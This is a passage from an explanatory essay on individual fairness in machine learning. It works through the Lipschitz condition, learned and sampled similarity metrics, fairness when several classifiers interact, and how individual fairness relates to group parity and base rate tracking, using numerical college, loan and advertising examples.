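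Fleisher doesn't conclude that designers should stop asking people. Moral philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases, which may be just as biased, but they test these intuitions against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure. This method is known as reflective equilibrium. A learned metric needs a similar outside check, and Fleisher suggests comparing results between groups. In the example, applicants from S may turn out to have much lower chances than applicants from T. This would alert the college to a problem that no single pair had revealed, but the college would still have to work out whether the metric was at fault and which distances to correct.

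## Training and checking systems, and combining several tasks

Dwork and colleagues' linear program assigns chances to a fixed list of people, such as this year's 1,000 applicants. A trained system also has to handle next year's applicants, who will form pairs that nobody has examined. The college may not know the similarity metric d for every pair of this year's applicants either, since most ways of obtaining it start from human judgments about a small sample.

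### What a sample can guarantee

If d can be any function, the distances between some pairs can't be inferred from judgments about others. A panel might rate 10,000 of the college's 499,500 pairs, and a pair outside that sample could still be at distance 0 or 1. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, therefore consider it impossible to guarantee the Lipschitz condition for every pair from a sample of judgments. Methods that learn a Mahalanobis distance avoid this problem only by assuming that d has a particular form.

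Kim and colleagues relax the condition in two ways. They first add a small slack τ, so that two people's scores may differ by at most d(x, y) + τ. If τ is 0.03, the scores of two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by up to 0.13. This condition still applies to every pair, so they also replace single pairs with sets of pairs. Within each set, the *average* difference in scores may exceed the average distance by at most τ. They call this metric multifairness.

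How much this protects people depends on which sets are used. Suppose the only set consists of all pairs with one member from group P and one from group Q, and the average distance between them for a loan decision is 0.3 because P has better credit overall. A lender could give everyone in P a chance of a loan 0.3 higher than everyone in Q. The average difference in treatment would match the average distance, but unqualified members of P would have a better chance of a loan than qualified members of Q.

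Kim and colleagues therefore use a very large collection of overlapping sets, such as every set that a short rule about the applicants' features can pick out. If the pairs in one of these sets are close on average, the guarantee limits the difference in chances for most of them individually, and nobody has to know in advance which sets those are. Suppose the average distance in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03. The average difference in chances is then at most 0.05, so no more than a quarter of the pairs can differ by more than 0.2, or the average would be higher.

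The number of judgments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles it. Halving τ roughly quadruples the number of judgments. Each set must also make up a reasonable share of the sampled pairs, which is a problem for small minorities. Kim and colleagues answer that a regulator can choose which pairs to sample and include more from the groups it wants to protect.

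Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, assume that d is fully known and deal with people the system has never seen. They call a classifier h approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and y drawn at random from the population,

Pr[ |h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + γ ] ≤ α.

Here γ is a slack like τ, and α is the share of pairs that may violate the condition even with that slack. No sample can support a guarantee for every pair, which would require α to be 0. Suppose the college divides 1,000 past applicants into 500 separate pairs and finds no violations. If 0.6 per cent of all pairs violated the condition, a sample of 500 would contain no violations about 5 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker still if the college used the same applicants to train the system.

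Rothblum and Yona prove that when α is above 0, any classifier that is approximately fair on the sample is almost as fair in the population, provided there is enough data and the class of classifiers isn't too complex. To halve the allowance for error in both α and γ, the college needs about 16 times as much data. Rothblum and Yona also show that, under mild cryptographic assumptions, there is a task with a simple rule that is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate, but that efficient learning methods can't learn well if they must be perfectly fair. Any such method does little better than guessing, though an efficient method that aims for approximate fairness can succeed.

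Under the approximate version, the violations can all fall on the same people. If α is 0.01, about 4,995 of the pairs among 1,000 applicants may break the rule. Any five applicants appear in only 4,985 pairs, so the college could mistreat those five relative to every other applicant. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that single people and small groups have no protection, while any group whose share of the population is much larger than α has some on average. This is a significant concession, because the principle's appeal was that one rejected applicant could point to one similar applicant who got in.

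### Training a system to ignore a name

To test employers for discrimination, researchers sometimes send out CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, a method called a correspondence study. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, build a similar test into training. They start with a metric that ignores changes along certain "sensitive directions", such as the difference between one name and another. Training then repeats three steps:

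1. Take a batch of people from the training data, each with a known correct answer.
2. For each person, search for an altered version who is close to them under the metric but on whom the system makes the largest error.
3. Adjust the system to give the original person's correct answer for the altered version.

The search can change people's data only by a limited amount, measured by the metric. Changes along the sensitive directions don't count toward this limit, so the search can try any name but can't turn a weak applicant into a strong one. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, which compares predictions for different people, the method compares each prediction with the correct answer. It also limits the average error, so it detects unfairness only in aggregate.

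One experiment used a system that rates words as positive or negative. The system learned from words such as "smart" and "anxiety", but when given people's names, it rated those typical of white Americans more positively than those typical of African Americans. Yurochkin and colleagues trained one version to ignore differences among popular baby names in New York, and another to ignore differences among the 94 names in the test itself. They also compared the ratings of "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food".

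| Training | Accuracy | Gap between white and Black names | Gap between Italian and Mexican food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 7.01 | 4.10 |
| Ignoring baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ignoring the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 1.11 |

The last version did best on the names it had trained on but worse on food. Yurochkin and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the expert's list. A system can therefore pass a test with swapped names and still have a related bias that the test doesn't cover.

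The other experiment was to predict whether people earn at least $50,000, using records of about 45,000 people. The sensitive directions were sex, race and the combination of other features that best predicted sex. Changing "husband" to "wife" or the reverse left the prediction the same for 93.4 per cent of people, up from 84.8 per cent with standard training. Balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight, fell from 82.9 to 78.9 per cent. Removing the sensitive directions from the data before training kept balanced accuracy at 82.7 per cent, but raised the share of unchanged predictions only to 86.8 per cent. A method designed for group fairness reduced the gaps between the sexes but lowered that share to 80.7 per cent.

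Some of the lost accuracy may have come from prejudice in the records, but a system that can't respond to group membership also loses information it may need to treat people fairly. In the college example, such a system can treat a gifted engineer from S and a gifted economist from T alike only if it treats all engineers and economists alike, and then it can't pick out the gifted applicants in either group.

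Some researchers build this restriction into the metric. In *iFair*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) convert people's records into new ones that preserve the distances between them, and calculate those distances only from features that are not protected. They say they depart from Dwork and colleagues' definition deliberately, because protected features should play no role in a decision. This is reasonable when the other features mean the same thing in every group, but the college example shows what happens when they don't.

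### Checking a finished system

Researchers commonly use two numbers to check a system for individual fairness. The first is neighbour consistency, which compares each person's score with the average score of the k people most like them. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use five neighbours and report the average gap, so a lower number is better:

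CON = average over all x of | f(x) − mean of f over x's k nearest neighbours |.

The second number is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. For each pair, the researcher divides the difference in scores by the distance between the two people. The Lipschitz condition holds if the largest of these ratios is at most 1. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the 99th percentile instead of the largest ratio because it is more stable. With 1,000 applicants, this ignores the 4,995 pairs with the largest ratios, where people have the strongest grounds for complaint.

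Consistency can also miss unfairness because it averages over neighbours. Suppose an applicant has a 0.6 chance of admission, and of their five nearest neighbours, three are certain to be admitted and two are certain to be rejected. The neighbours' average chance is also 0.6, so the gap is 0, even though each neighbour's chance differs from the applicant's by at least 0.4. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report that Waller and colleagues raised this concern about averaging in 2025 and also noted that the measure is sensitive to the choice of metric.

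That choice is the more serious problem, because both checks need a value for d and researchers often use plain distance between the recorded features. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues did so "for simplicity", but note that a faithful metric requires deep knowledge of the case. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines similar individuals by their input features, though it adds that choosing a suitable metric depends on context and often requires expert input.

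Plain distance ignores the task. If one database held Ana's and Ben's debts, missed payments, blood oxygen and breathing rate, plain distance would put them as far apart for a loan as for a hospital bed. The result also depends on the units. A £1,000 difference in income counts as 1,000 if the file records pounds and as 1 if it records thousands of pounds. Putting all the features on a common scale removes this problem but gives them equal weight, which is a judgment about the task that nobody has defended. In Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' simulated data, the features include membership of the protected group, so plain distance separates two people who differ only in that membership.

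Even an example that looks obvious can depend on the metric. Lahoti and colleagues examined the results for "Brand Strategist" on the German job site Xing in January 2017. The top ten passed a test of group fairness between women and men, but a man with scores of 139 for work experience and 25 for education ranked fifth, while a woman with 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth. They call the two very similar. An employer who cared about education would rank her higher, and one who cared only about experience would rank him slightly higher, but neither view would easily explain a gap of 25 places.

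Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' method links each person to their nearest neighbours and repeatedly moves linked people's scores towards one another. They tested it on German credit records, COMPAS and the income data that Yurochkin and colleagues used. On the credit records, which cover 1,000 people, the method lost 2 per cent of accuracy and improved both consistency and the gap in acceptance rates between age groups by 33 per cent. Averaged over all the datasets, the version with nearest-neighbour links lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, the gap in acceptance rates by 13.2 and the consistency gap by 4.5. The estimated Lipschitz constant fell by only 0.006.

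Part of the gain in consistency comes from the method's design, because it smooths scores using the same kind of distance that the check uses to choose neighbours. A stricter test would use a metric that people had constructed for lending or bail. The method also gave race more relative weight on the COMPAS data than an ordinary logistic regression did. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues interpret this as the model using race to counteract bias, which is the opposite of Yurochkin and colleagues' approach.

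Recommender systems, which choose songs or films for each user, need a different check because users want different things. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026), Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues reviewed the measures of fairness between individual users that don't require data such as age or race. Most compare recommendation quality across users but ignore whether the users are similar. One compares the items that similar users receive but ignores whether the users like them. The researchers found no measure that combined user similarity with recommendation quality, so they proposed one called PUF. It multiplies the difference in quality between two users by their similarity, then averages over all pairs. If one user likes half of their recommendations and another likes a tenth, the pair contributes 0.36 when their similarity is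 0.9 and 0.04 when it is 0.1.

The researchers tested PUF with seven recommenders on four datasets of music, videos and films. In one test, they began by giving every user items they liked, then switched 10 per cent of users at a time to items they didn't like. Unfairness should peak when half the users have good recommendations and half have bad ones. PUF and the standard deviation of recommendation quality both followed this pattern, but the standard deviation doesn't change when users become more or less similar. In another test, the researchers gave the most similar users recommendations of the most equal quality. PUF was close to 0, as it should be, while the older measure based on similarity stayed at about 0.8.

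PUF can make recommenders hard to tell apart, a fault that Rampisela and colleagues criticise in a rival measure whose values never exceed 0.0052. On one video dataset, where few users have much in common, PUF values range only from about 0.0001 to 0.0003. The fairest recommender by PUF on that dataset is a very poor one, with a quality score of 0.0091 against 0.0381 for the best. It resembles the classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition by treating everyone equally badly. PUF also defines similarity as having watched or listened to the same things, which is easy to record but may not reflect what users now want.

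### When two fair advertisers compete

All these checks examine one system at a time. As an earlier section explained, a decision that uses only the output of a fair classifier remains fair. However, *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a system of several interacting fair classifiers is not necessarily fair.

Suppose a web page has space for one advertisement, and a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser both want it. Fay and Gita are equally qualified for the job, so the distance between them is 0 for the job task. Fay has just had a baby and is likely to buy household goods, while Gita isn't, so the distance between them is 0.6 for the household goods task. The job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. The household goods advertiser bids for Fay with probability 0.7 and for Gita with probability 0.1. Each advertiser satisfies the Lipschitz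 condition for its own task.

If the household advertiser pays more, it wins whenever both bid. Fay then sees the job advertisement only if the household advertiser doesn't bid and the job advertiser does, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. For Gita, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Fay and Gita are equally qualified, so under the metric for jobs their chances should be the same, but they differ by 0.48.

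| Rule for the space | Fay sees the job ad | Gita sees the job ad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household ad wins ties | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| A coin settles ties | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| A coin picks the advertiser first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Breaking ties with a coin flip only halves the gap. Giving the job advertiser priority would close it for Fay and Gita but could harm people who want the same household goods but have different qualifications. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any tie-breaking rule, and any two tasks whose metrics put at least some people at intermediate distances, there are two advertisers who are fair separately but unfair together.

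Their remedy, called RandomizeThenClassify, is the last row of the table. Before anyone bids, the platform picks one advertiser at random, with the same probabilities for every viewer, and only that advertiser decides whether to show its advertisement. This multiplies every viewer's chance of seeing a given advertisement by the same number, here one half, so the differences between viewers shrink by the same factor. The platform can do this without changing either advertiser's system or asking the advertisers to cooperate.

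However, the remedy leaves the advertising space empty more often. When the household advertiser won ties, Fay had a 0.94 chance of seeing some advertisement and Gita a 0.82 chance. Under the remedy, these chances fall to 0.75 and 0.45. A platform that earns money from each advertisement has little reason to accept this unless a regulator requires it.

The problem also occurs in practice. Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for science and technology careers. The advertiser meant it to be gender-neutral, but it was delivered unevenly because other advertisers competed strongly for some viewers' attention.

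An advertiser that notices such a gap may make things worse by correcting it at group level. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are qualified for a job, and a household advertiser always outbids the job advertiser for the 40 women who are new mothers. If the job advertisement reaches half of everyone else, 50 men and 30 women see it. The job advertiser can bid more for women and reach 50 of the 60 who aren't new mothers. Equal numbers of women and men then see the advertisement, but still no new mothers do. The job advertiser may be unable to notice this, because it may not know who has children and the law may forbid it to ask.

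### Several colleges, and one queue

Students usually apply to more than one college, and many care most about getting into at least one. Suppose two colleges each give one applicant a 0.5 chance and another a 0.01 chance, and the distance between the two applicants is 0.49. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 0.75 and about 0.02, a gap of 0.73, which exceeds the distance between them even though both colleges are fair.

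The gap eventually shrinks as the number of colleges rises, because anyone with some chance at each will probably get in somewhere, but this can take more applications than most people make. For applicants with chances of 0.5 and 0.1 at every college, the gap exceeds the permitted 0.4 for anything from two to eight colleges. Dwork and Ilvento also show that adding colleges never breaks the condition if every applicant has at least an even chance at each one, though selective colleges don't meet that requirement. Application fees can also give identical students different chances. If two such students each have a 0.3 chance at every college, one who can afford a single fee has a 0.3 chance of a place, while one who can afford five has a 0.83 chance.

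A student may also need two favourable decisions at once. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, a university admits ten equally qualified students, two of whom can pay without help. The aid office has limited money and offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability, say 0.4. The two with money can attend regardless, while each of the other eight has a 0.4 chance of being able to attend. Admissions and aid each treated the ten identically, but a student's chance of attending depends on family wealth. To judge this result, someone has to decide which metric applies to the combined outcome, and neither office is responsible for that.

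Differential privacy is easier to track across combined tasks than individual fairness. If two analyses of a database each have a limit on what they reveal, together they reveal at most the sum of those limits, so a regulator can keep a running total. Individual fairness has no such total, because combining decisions can widen or narrow the gap in how two people are treated, and each task has its own metric. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts of a system separately can't establish whether the whole is fair or unfair.

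Even a single classifier can become unfair if it considers people in sequence. Suppose a company has one job, interviews applicants in the order they apply and offers each the job with probability 0.5 until someone has it. The first applicant has a 0.5 chance and the fifth about 0.03, which favors friends of the staff, who probably heard about the job first. Shuffling the applicants before the interviews solves this if the company can wait for everyone to apply. If it must decide on each person immediately, doesn't know how many will apply and has to fill a fixed number of jobs, Dwork and Ilvento prove that no procedure is fair for every possible order. For example, a company that needs three people and has seen only three may have to hire them all in case nobody else applies, which leaves a fourth applicant with no chance.

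## How the condition relates to equality between groups

The Lipschitz condition isn't defined in terms of groups, but it limits how unequal the results of two groups, S and T, can be. If most people in S are similar for the task to people in T, the groups' acceptance rates can't be far apart, because the condition requires similar people to have similar chances. Dwork and colleagues worked out how far apart the rates can be.

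### Moving one group onto the other

Suppose a college gives applicants scores from 0 to 1, and the distance d between two applicants is the difference between their scores. Half of group S scores 0.2 and the other half 0.6, while half of group T scores 0.4 and the other half 0.8.

The Earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that the people in one group must move to match the distribution of the other. Here the average is smallest when everyone in S moves up by 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, so the Earthmover distance is 0.2. Moving the low scorers up to 0.8 and the others down to 0.4 would also match T, but the average move would be 0.4.

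Dwork and colleagues prove that if d is a metric and no distance exceeds 1, the Earthmover distance equals the largest gap in acceptance rates that a classifier can produce while satisfying the Lipschitz condition under total variation. The college reaches this limit if it accepts each applicant with a probability equal to their score, which gives acceptance rates of 0.4 for S and 0.6 for T.

The gap can't exceed 0.2 because the plan with the shortest average move pairs each applicant from S with the applicant from T whose position they take, 0.2 away. The chances of the two applicants in each pair differ by at most 0.2, so the two groups' average chances do too. Every plan gives a limit on the gap, and the one with the shortest average move gives the lowest.

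Proving that some classifier always reaches the lowest limit is harder. Finding the most unequal classifier that the condition allows is a linear program, and so is finding the plan with the smallest average distance. The two programs are duals, so the maximum of one equals the minimum of the other. This works only if distances are at most 1. If everyone in S were at distance 3 from everyone in T, the Earthmover distance would be 3, but acceptance rates can't differ by more than 1.

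Two groups can have the same average score and still be far apart in Earthmover distance. Suppose half of S score 0.2 and half score 0.8, while everyone in T scores 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but the distance between the groups is 0.3. A college that wanted unusual applicants could accept each person with a probability equal to the distance of their score from 0.5, which would give S an acceptance rate of 0.3 and T a rate of 0.

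The theorem also covers more than two outcomes, because the outcomes that S receives more often can count as one outcome and the rest as another. Under D∞, the ratio-based measure, the Earthmover distance is still an upper limit, but classifiers may not reach it. In the first example, two people who are 0.2 apart can differ in their chances by slightly less than 0.1 under D∞, so the gap between the groups is also below 0.1. Dwork and colleagues leave open what the exact limit is in general.

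*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls the Earthmover distance by its more common name, the Wasserstein distance, and summarises the result by saying that individual and group fairness are compatible when two groups have similar distributions of features. However, only the features that d takes into account need to be similarly distributed. If d ignores height, S and T can differ in height by any amount without affecting the result.

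The limit depends on the metric. If the college halves every distance, so that applicants with scores of 0.2 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart instead of 0.4, the largest possible gap between the groups falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Whoever chooses d therefore also determines how much inequality between groups the condition allows, even if they think only about pairs of individuals.

### A loan advertisement that drives a group away

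Dwork and colleagues use a loan example to show what happens when the groups are far apart. In it, 100 of 1,000 people belong to S, and a metric based on something like credit scores divides everyone into two clusters. The distance between two people is at or near 0 if they are in the same cluster and near the maximum if they are not.

| | Lower credit | Higher credit |
|---|---|---|
| Group S | 90 | 10 |
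| Group T | 90 | 810 |

A lender shows the higher cluster a loan with good terms and the lower cluster one with worse terms. The lender treats similar people alike, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but only 10 per cent of S see the better offer, compared with 90 per cent of T. This seems fair in one way, since the people who see the better offer are more able to repay.

Requiring statistical parity as well would force the lender to give everyone the same chance of seeing the better offer, whatever their credit. Everyone in the lower cluster must already have the same chance p, and everyone in the higher cluster the same chance q. The rate for S is 0.9p + 0.1q and the rate for T is 0.1p + 0.9q, and these are equal only if p = q.

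Without parity, a lender that wants to get rid of S can replace the worse offer with an openly hostile message. This drives away 90 people from each group, which is 90 per cent of S but only 10 per cent of T. The lender still satisfies the condition, because it sends everyone in the lower cluster the same message. Banning insulting advertisements would stop this, but the lender could do almost as well by offering an interest rate that nobody would accept.

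Dwork and colleagues say their condition prevents lenders from cutting off a segment of the population in which S is over-represented. The loan example shows that this protection works only if the metric places people in that segment close to people outside it.

### Fair affirmative action

For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose a method that guarantees parity and gives up part of the Lipschitz condition instead. They call it "fair affirmative action". It keeps the condition for pairs within S and pairs within T but relaxes it for pairs with one member from each group. This also makes sense if distances between the groups are less reliable than distances within them, as they would be if a test understated the ability of everyone in S. The method works as follows:

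1. Give each person x in S a list of chances μ_x of having each member of T as a stand-in. Taken together, the lists must use all the members of T about equally, and similar people in S must have similar lists. Among the possible sets of lists, choose the one that puts people closest to their stand-ins on average.
2. Replace the decision maker's loss function for each y in T with L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σ μ_x(y)L(x, a), summing over everyone in S. The cost of giving y an outcome now includes the cost of giving it to the people whom y stands in for.
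3. Solve the usual linear program for T alone, using L′.
4. Draw a stand-in for each person in S from their list, and give the person the stand-in's chances.

Parity holds because S as a whole has the same mixture of chances as T. In the college example, applicants from S score 0.2 or 0.6, and applicants from T score 0.4 or 0.8. The two kinds of applicant from S are 0.4 apart, so their lists can differ by at most 0.4 in total variation. This rules out the natural matching, which pairs 0.2 with 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.8. The best the method can do is to give the low scorers from S a stand-in who scores 0.4 with probability 0.7 and one who scores 0.8 with probability 0.3, and to reverse these probabilities for the high scorers. The average distance between applicants from S and their stand-ins is then 0.26.

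The other way to reach parity is to use an adjusted similarity metric that offsets a disadvantage, for instance by adding points to some applicants' test scores. Dwork and colleagues justify this partly on the grounds that the original metric misses potential that people couldn't develop because they had fewer resources. On this view, the strongest applicants in S should count as similar to the strongest in T, rather than to those in T with the same scores. In the example, adding 0.2 to every score in S makes the two distributions identical, so the Earthmover distance falls to 0 and the Lipschitz condition guarantees parity.

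To compare the methods, suppose that S and T are the same size, and the college has places for 60 per cent of the applicants and prefers higher scores. The best choices are:

| | Lipschitz condition only | Condition plus parity | Fair affirmative action | Adjusted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for S, score 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Chance for T, score 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
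| Chance for S, score 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Chance for T, score 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Acceptance rate for S | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Acceptance rate for T | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average score of those admitted | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The second column, one of several equally good solutions, shows that the college can satisfy both parity and the full condition without treating everyone alike, but this column has the lowest average score. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves a related general result. The predictions with the lowest squared error among those that satisfy parity can't also satisfy a Lipschitz condition, so a decision maker who wants both must accept less accuracy.

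Under fair affirmative action, an applicant from S who scores 0.6 and one from T who scores 0.4 are 0.2 apart, so the condition permits their chances to differ by at most 0.2, but they differ by 0.28. The applicant from T also has a worse chance than someone from S who scores only 0.2. The size of a violation is the amount by which the difference in chances exceeds the permitted difference. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest violation between each person in S and anyone in T, averaged over S, is at most the average distance to a stand-in, which is 0.26 here.

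In this example, fair affirmative action slightly lowers the chance of the high scorers from S, from 0.70 to 0.68, and raises the chance of the low scorers from 0.30 to 0.52. This happens because total variation counts any two stand-ins as completely different, however similar they are, so the method has to mix high-scoring and low-scoring stand-ins. The adjusted metric avoids this problem and gives the high scorers a chance of 0.80. But the violation under the original metric is larger, because the applicant from S who scores 0.6 now has a chance 0.40 higher than the applicant from T who scores 0.4.

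Requiring parity and dropping the condition between the groups would be simpler, but it would let a hostile college give low scorers from S a 0.8 chance of admission and high scorers from S a 0.4 chance, then wait for the low scorers to fail. Fair affirmative action makes this harder because it keeps each person as close as possible to their stand-ins.

The designer can also leave out step 2, so the decision maker has no say in what happens to S. Dwork and colleagues think this could suit a company that knows little about S or that has a special legal status because of past discrimination. They leave open how to treat protected groups that overlap, such as one defined by race and another by sex.

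Adding the same number of points to everyone in S often doesn't produce parity. If the scores were 0.3 and 0.5 in S and 0.4 and 0.8 in T, adding 0.2 to each score in S would raise them to 0.5 and 0.7. The groups' averages would then be equal, but the Earthmover distance between the groups would still be 0.1. The more general problem is to find a metric that gives S and T a small Earthmover distance while staying as close as possible to the original metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest changing mainly the distances between the groups and leaving those within each group unchanged, except perhaps for rescaling.

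A college might also want only part of the adjustment. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) accepts that individual and group fairness usually conflict and applies individual fairness only within groups. Its algorithm moves each group's scores a chosen fraction of the way towards a common distribution. If the common distribution is half at 0.3 and half at 0.7, moving halfway puts S at 0.25 and 0.65 and T at 0.35 and 0.75. The gap between the groups' averages falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the two scores within each group stay 0.4 apart. Preserving that distance matters because the algorithm uses a stricter standard of individual fairness than the Lipschitz condition, under which either shrinking or enlarging the differences between people is an error.

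### Is 1500 as good as 1600?

Many researchers treat individual and group fairness as rival goals. Binns argues that the two conflict only because people leave their assumptions about the causes of disadvantage unstated.

Suppose applicants from T have higher SAT scores on average than applicants from S. The college's admissions panel concludes that applicants from S face more adversity, which lowers their scores by an average of 100 points. The panel can account for this with an individual measure, by treating an applicant from S who scored 1500 as similar to one from T who scored 1600, or with a group measure, by requiring equal acceptance rates.

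If the panel concludes instead that the gap comes from applicants' own choices, such as how hard they studied, it can again use either kind of measure. It can compare the scores as they are, or it can require equal calibration, which means that a prediction is equally reliable for both groups. For instance, among applicants with a predicted 80 per cent chance of graduating, 80 per cent should graduate in S and in T. Binns sums up the options in a table like this one:

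| Cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Adjusted metric | Statistical parity |

The familiar conflict is between an unadjusted metric and statistical parity. A college that tries to satisfy both is assuming that the gap between groups is legitimate when it compares individuals but not when it compares the groups. An adjusted metric can just as easily conflict with equal calibration, and so can statistical parity.

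Technical papers often adopt the first assumption without defending it. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, reports that the standard definition measures similarity by non-sensitive features, which exclude race and sex. It also describes a counterfactual version, in which changing only a person's sensitive attribute should leave their prediction the same or nearly so. Both versions rule out extra points for S, which leaves only the unadjusted metric. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) calls the two kinds of fairness complementary, because group fairness concerns attributes that should be irrelevant and individual fairness concerns relevant ones. This division doesn't settle what to do when a relevant attribute, such as a test score, is distributed differently in the two groups.

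Binns makes the same argument about lending. Suppose women's repayment records look worse than men's, partly because bank clerks have been more lenient when men paid late. The bank could correct women's records in its similarity metric or change its data to make the groups' results more equal. Either way, a man might complain that he lost a loan to a woman with a worse record on paper. Individual fairness is supposed to prevent such complaints, but it doesn't when the metric accounts for the clerks' leniency toward men.

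The Earthmover theorem supports part of this argument. If the adjustment makes the two groups' distributions identical, parity follows from the Lipschitz condition. The other two measures are less closely linked. Predicting a 50 per cent chance of graduating for everyone satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any metric, but it isn't calibrated if 60 per cent of T graduate and 40 per cent of S do. Measures in the same row of the table share an assumption, but satisfying one doesn't always satisfy the other.

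Suppose the panel can't agree on the causes. An applicant from S has 1500 and one from T has 1550. One member thinks adversity explains none of the difference between the groups, another thinks it lowers the scores of applicants from S by 50 points, and a third thinks it lowers them by 100. The first puts the applicant from T 50 points ahead, the second considers the two equal, and the third puts the applicant from S 50 points ahead. Binns could fairly say that the members disagree about causes and not about which kind of fairness to use, but the panel still doesn't know whom to admit.

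The college might narrow the disagreement by checking whether students from S who scored 1500 graduate as often as students from T who scored 1600. If they don't, the third member can reply that students from S also face barriers after they arrive, a possibility that Binns raises. Part of the disagreement may also be moral rather than factual, as with the "we're all equal" assumption. Binns acknowledges that such assumptions are hard to settle empirically and politically, and that a decision maker may conclude that it shouldn't use an automated system at all.

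A conflict can also remain when everyone agrees about the causes. Suppose adversity lowered the scores of half the applicants from S by 200 points and did not affect the other half, so the average loss is 100. Two applicants from S would both have scored 1600 without adversity, but one scored 1400. If the college adds 100 points to every applicant from S, it corrects the group's average, but these two count as 1500 and 1700, although they should be at distance 0.

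Binns blames apparent conflicts on the "blunt application" of fairness measures and suggests finer adjustments, such as giving credit to someone who took an exam in their second language. If the college knew how much each person had lost, it could add 200 points to one score and none to the other, correcting both the individual scores and the group average. But often it will know only the average. It then faces a real conflict between the two kinds of fairness, even if the principles behind them are compatible.

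### Comparing similar groups

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, applies the idea of similar treatment to groups through base rate tracking, a rule he introduced in 2022. The rule concerns algorithms that give people a risk score between 0 and 1, such as their predicted chance of defaulting on a loan. In this example, a group's base rate is the share of its members who actually default. The rule requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another default, the first group's average score must be 0.1 higher.

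The rule requires the scores to differ by no more than the base rates, which is a Lipschitz condition for groups, and also by no less. The ordinary Lipschitz condition has no counterpart to this second requirement, so it allows a classifier to treat everyone the same. Eva thinks the second requirement is just as well motivated as the first. He argues that if women reoffend much less often than men, it would be plainly unfair to predict that they reoffend at a similar rate.

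He argues against the Lipschitz condition on the grounds that nobody has a principled way to choose the metric d. Suppose an algorithm predicts who will like the next James Bond film. One way to decide which people are similar for that task is to train a second algorithm to find the features that best predict who will like the film, and to build the metric from those features. But the second algorithm might be unfair too. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on without end. Exempting it would be odd if the condition is supposed to apply to every predictive algorithm.

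Several models may also predict equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Each model would give a different metric, and we couldn't use accuracy to choose between them. Eva considers letting each person choose their preferred metric, but someone optimistic about race relations might choose one that hides the bias against them. He also doubts that human judges could choose well among so many metrics, and repeats Fleisher's objection that their judgments share systematic biases.

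He argues that base rates avoid these problems. Two groups are similar for the Bond task to the extent that similar shares of them like the film, and anyone with the data can calculate those shares. Individuals can't be compared this way because, unlike groups, they have no internal statistics such as a base rate or an average score.

This objection is strong against a metric built from predictions alone, but weaker against one that people openly choose as a moral standard, which is closer to what Dwork and colleagues had in mind. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, which presents a way to learn the metric from experts' answers, calls group measures highly unsatisfactory in some areas.

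Eva tests base rate tracking and the Lipschitz condition on the six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. He finds that they do about equally well on four: open discrimination, hidden stand-ins for group membership, redlining, and cutting off a segment where the group is over-represented. Base rate tracking does worse on the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two borrowers from group S have default risks of 0.1 and 0.9, and a lender swaps their scores. The average score for S doesn't change, so the swap doesn't violate base rate tracking, but it would violate the Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric.

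The other difficult case is "reverse tokenism". A bank rejects one excellent applicant from T so that, when someone from S complains of discrimination, it can point to a better-qualified person whom it also rejected. Rejecting one person hardly affects the average for T.

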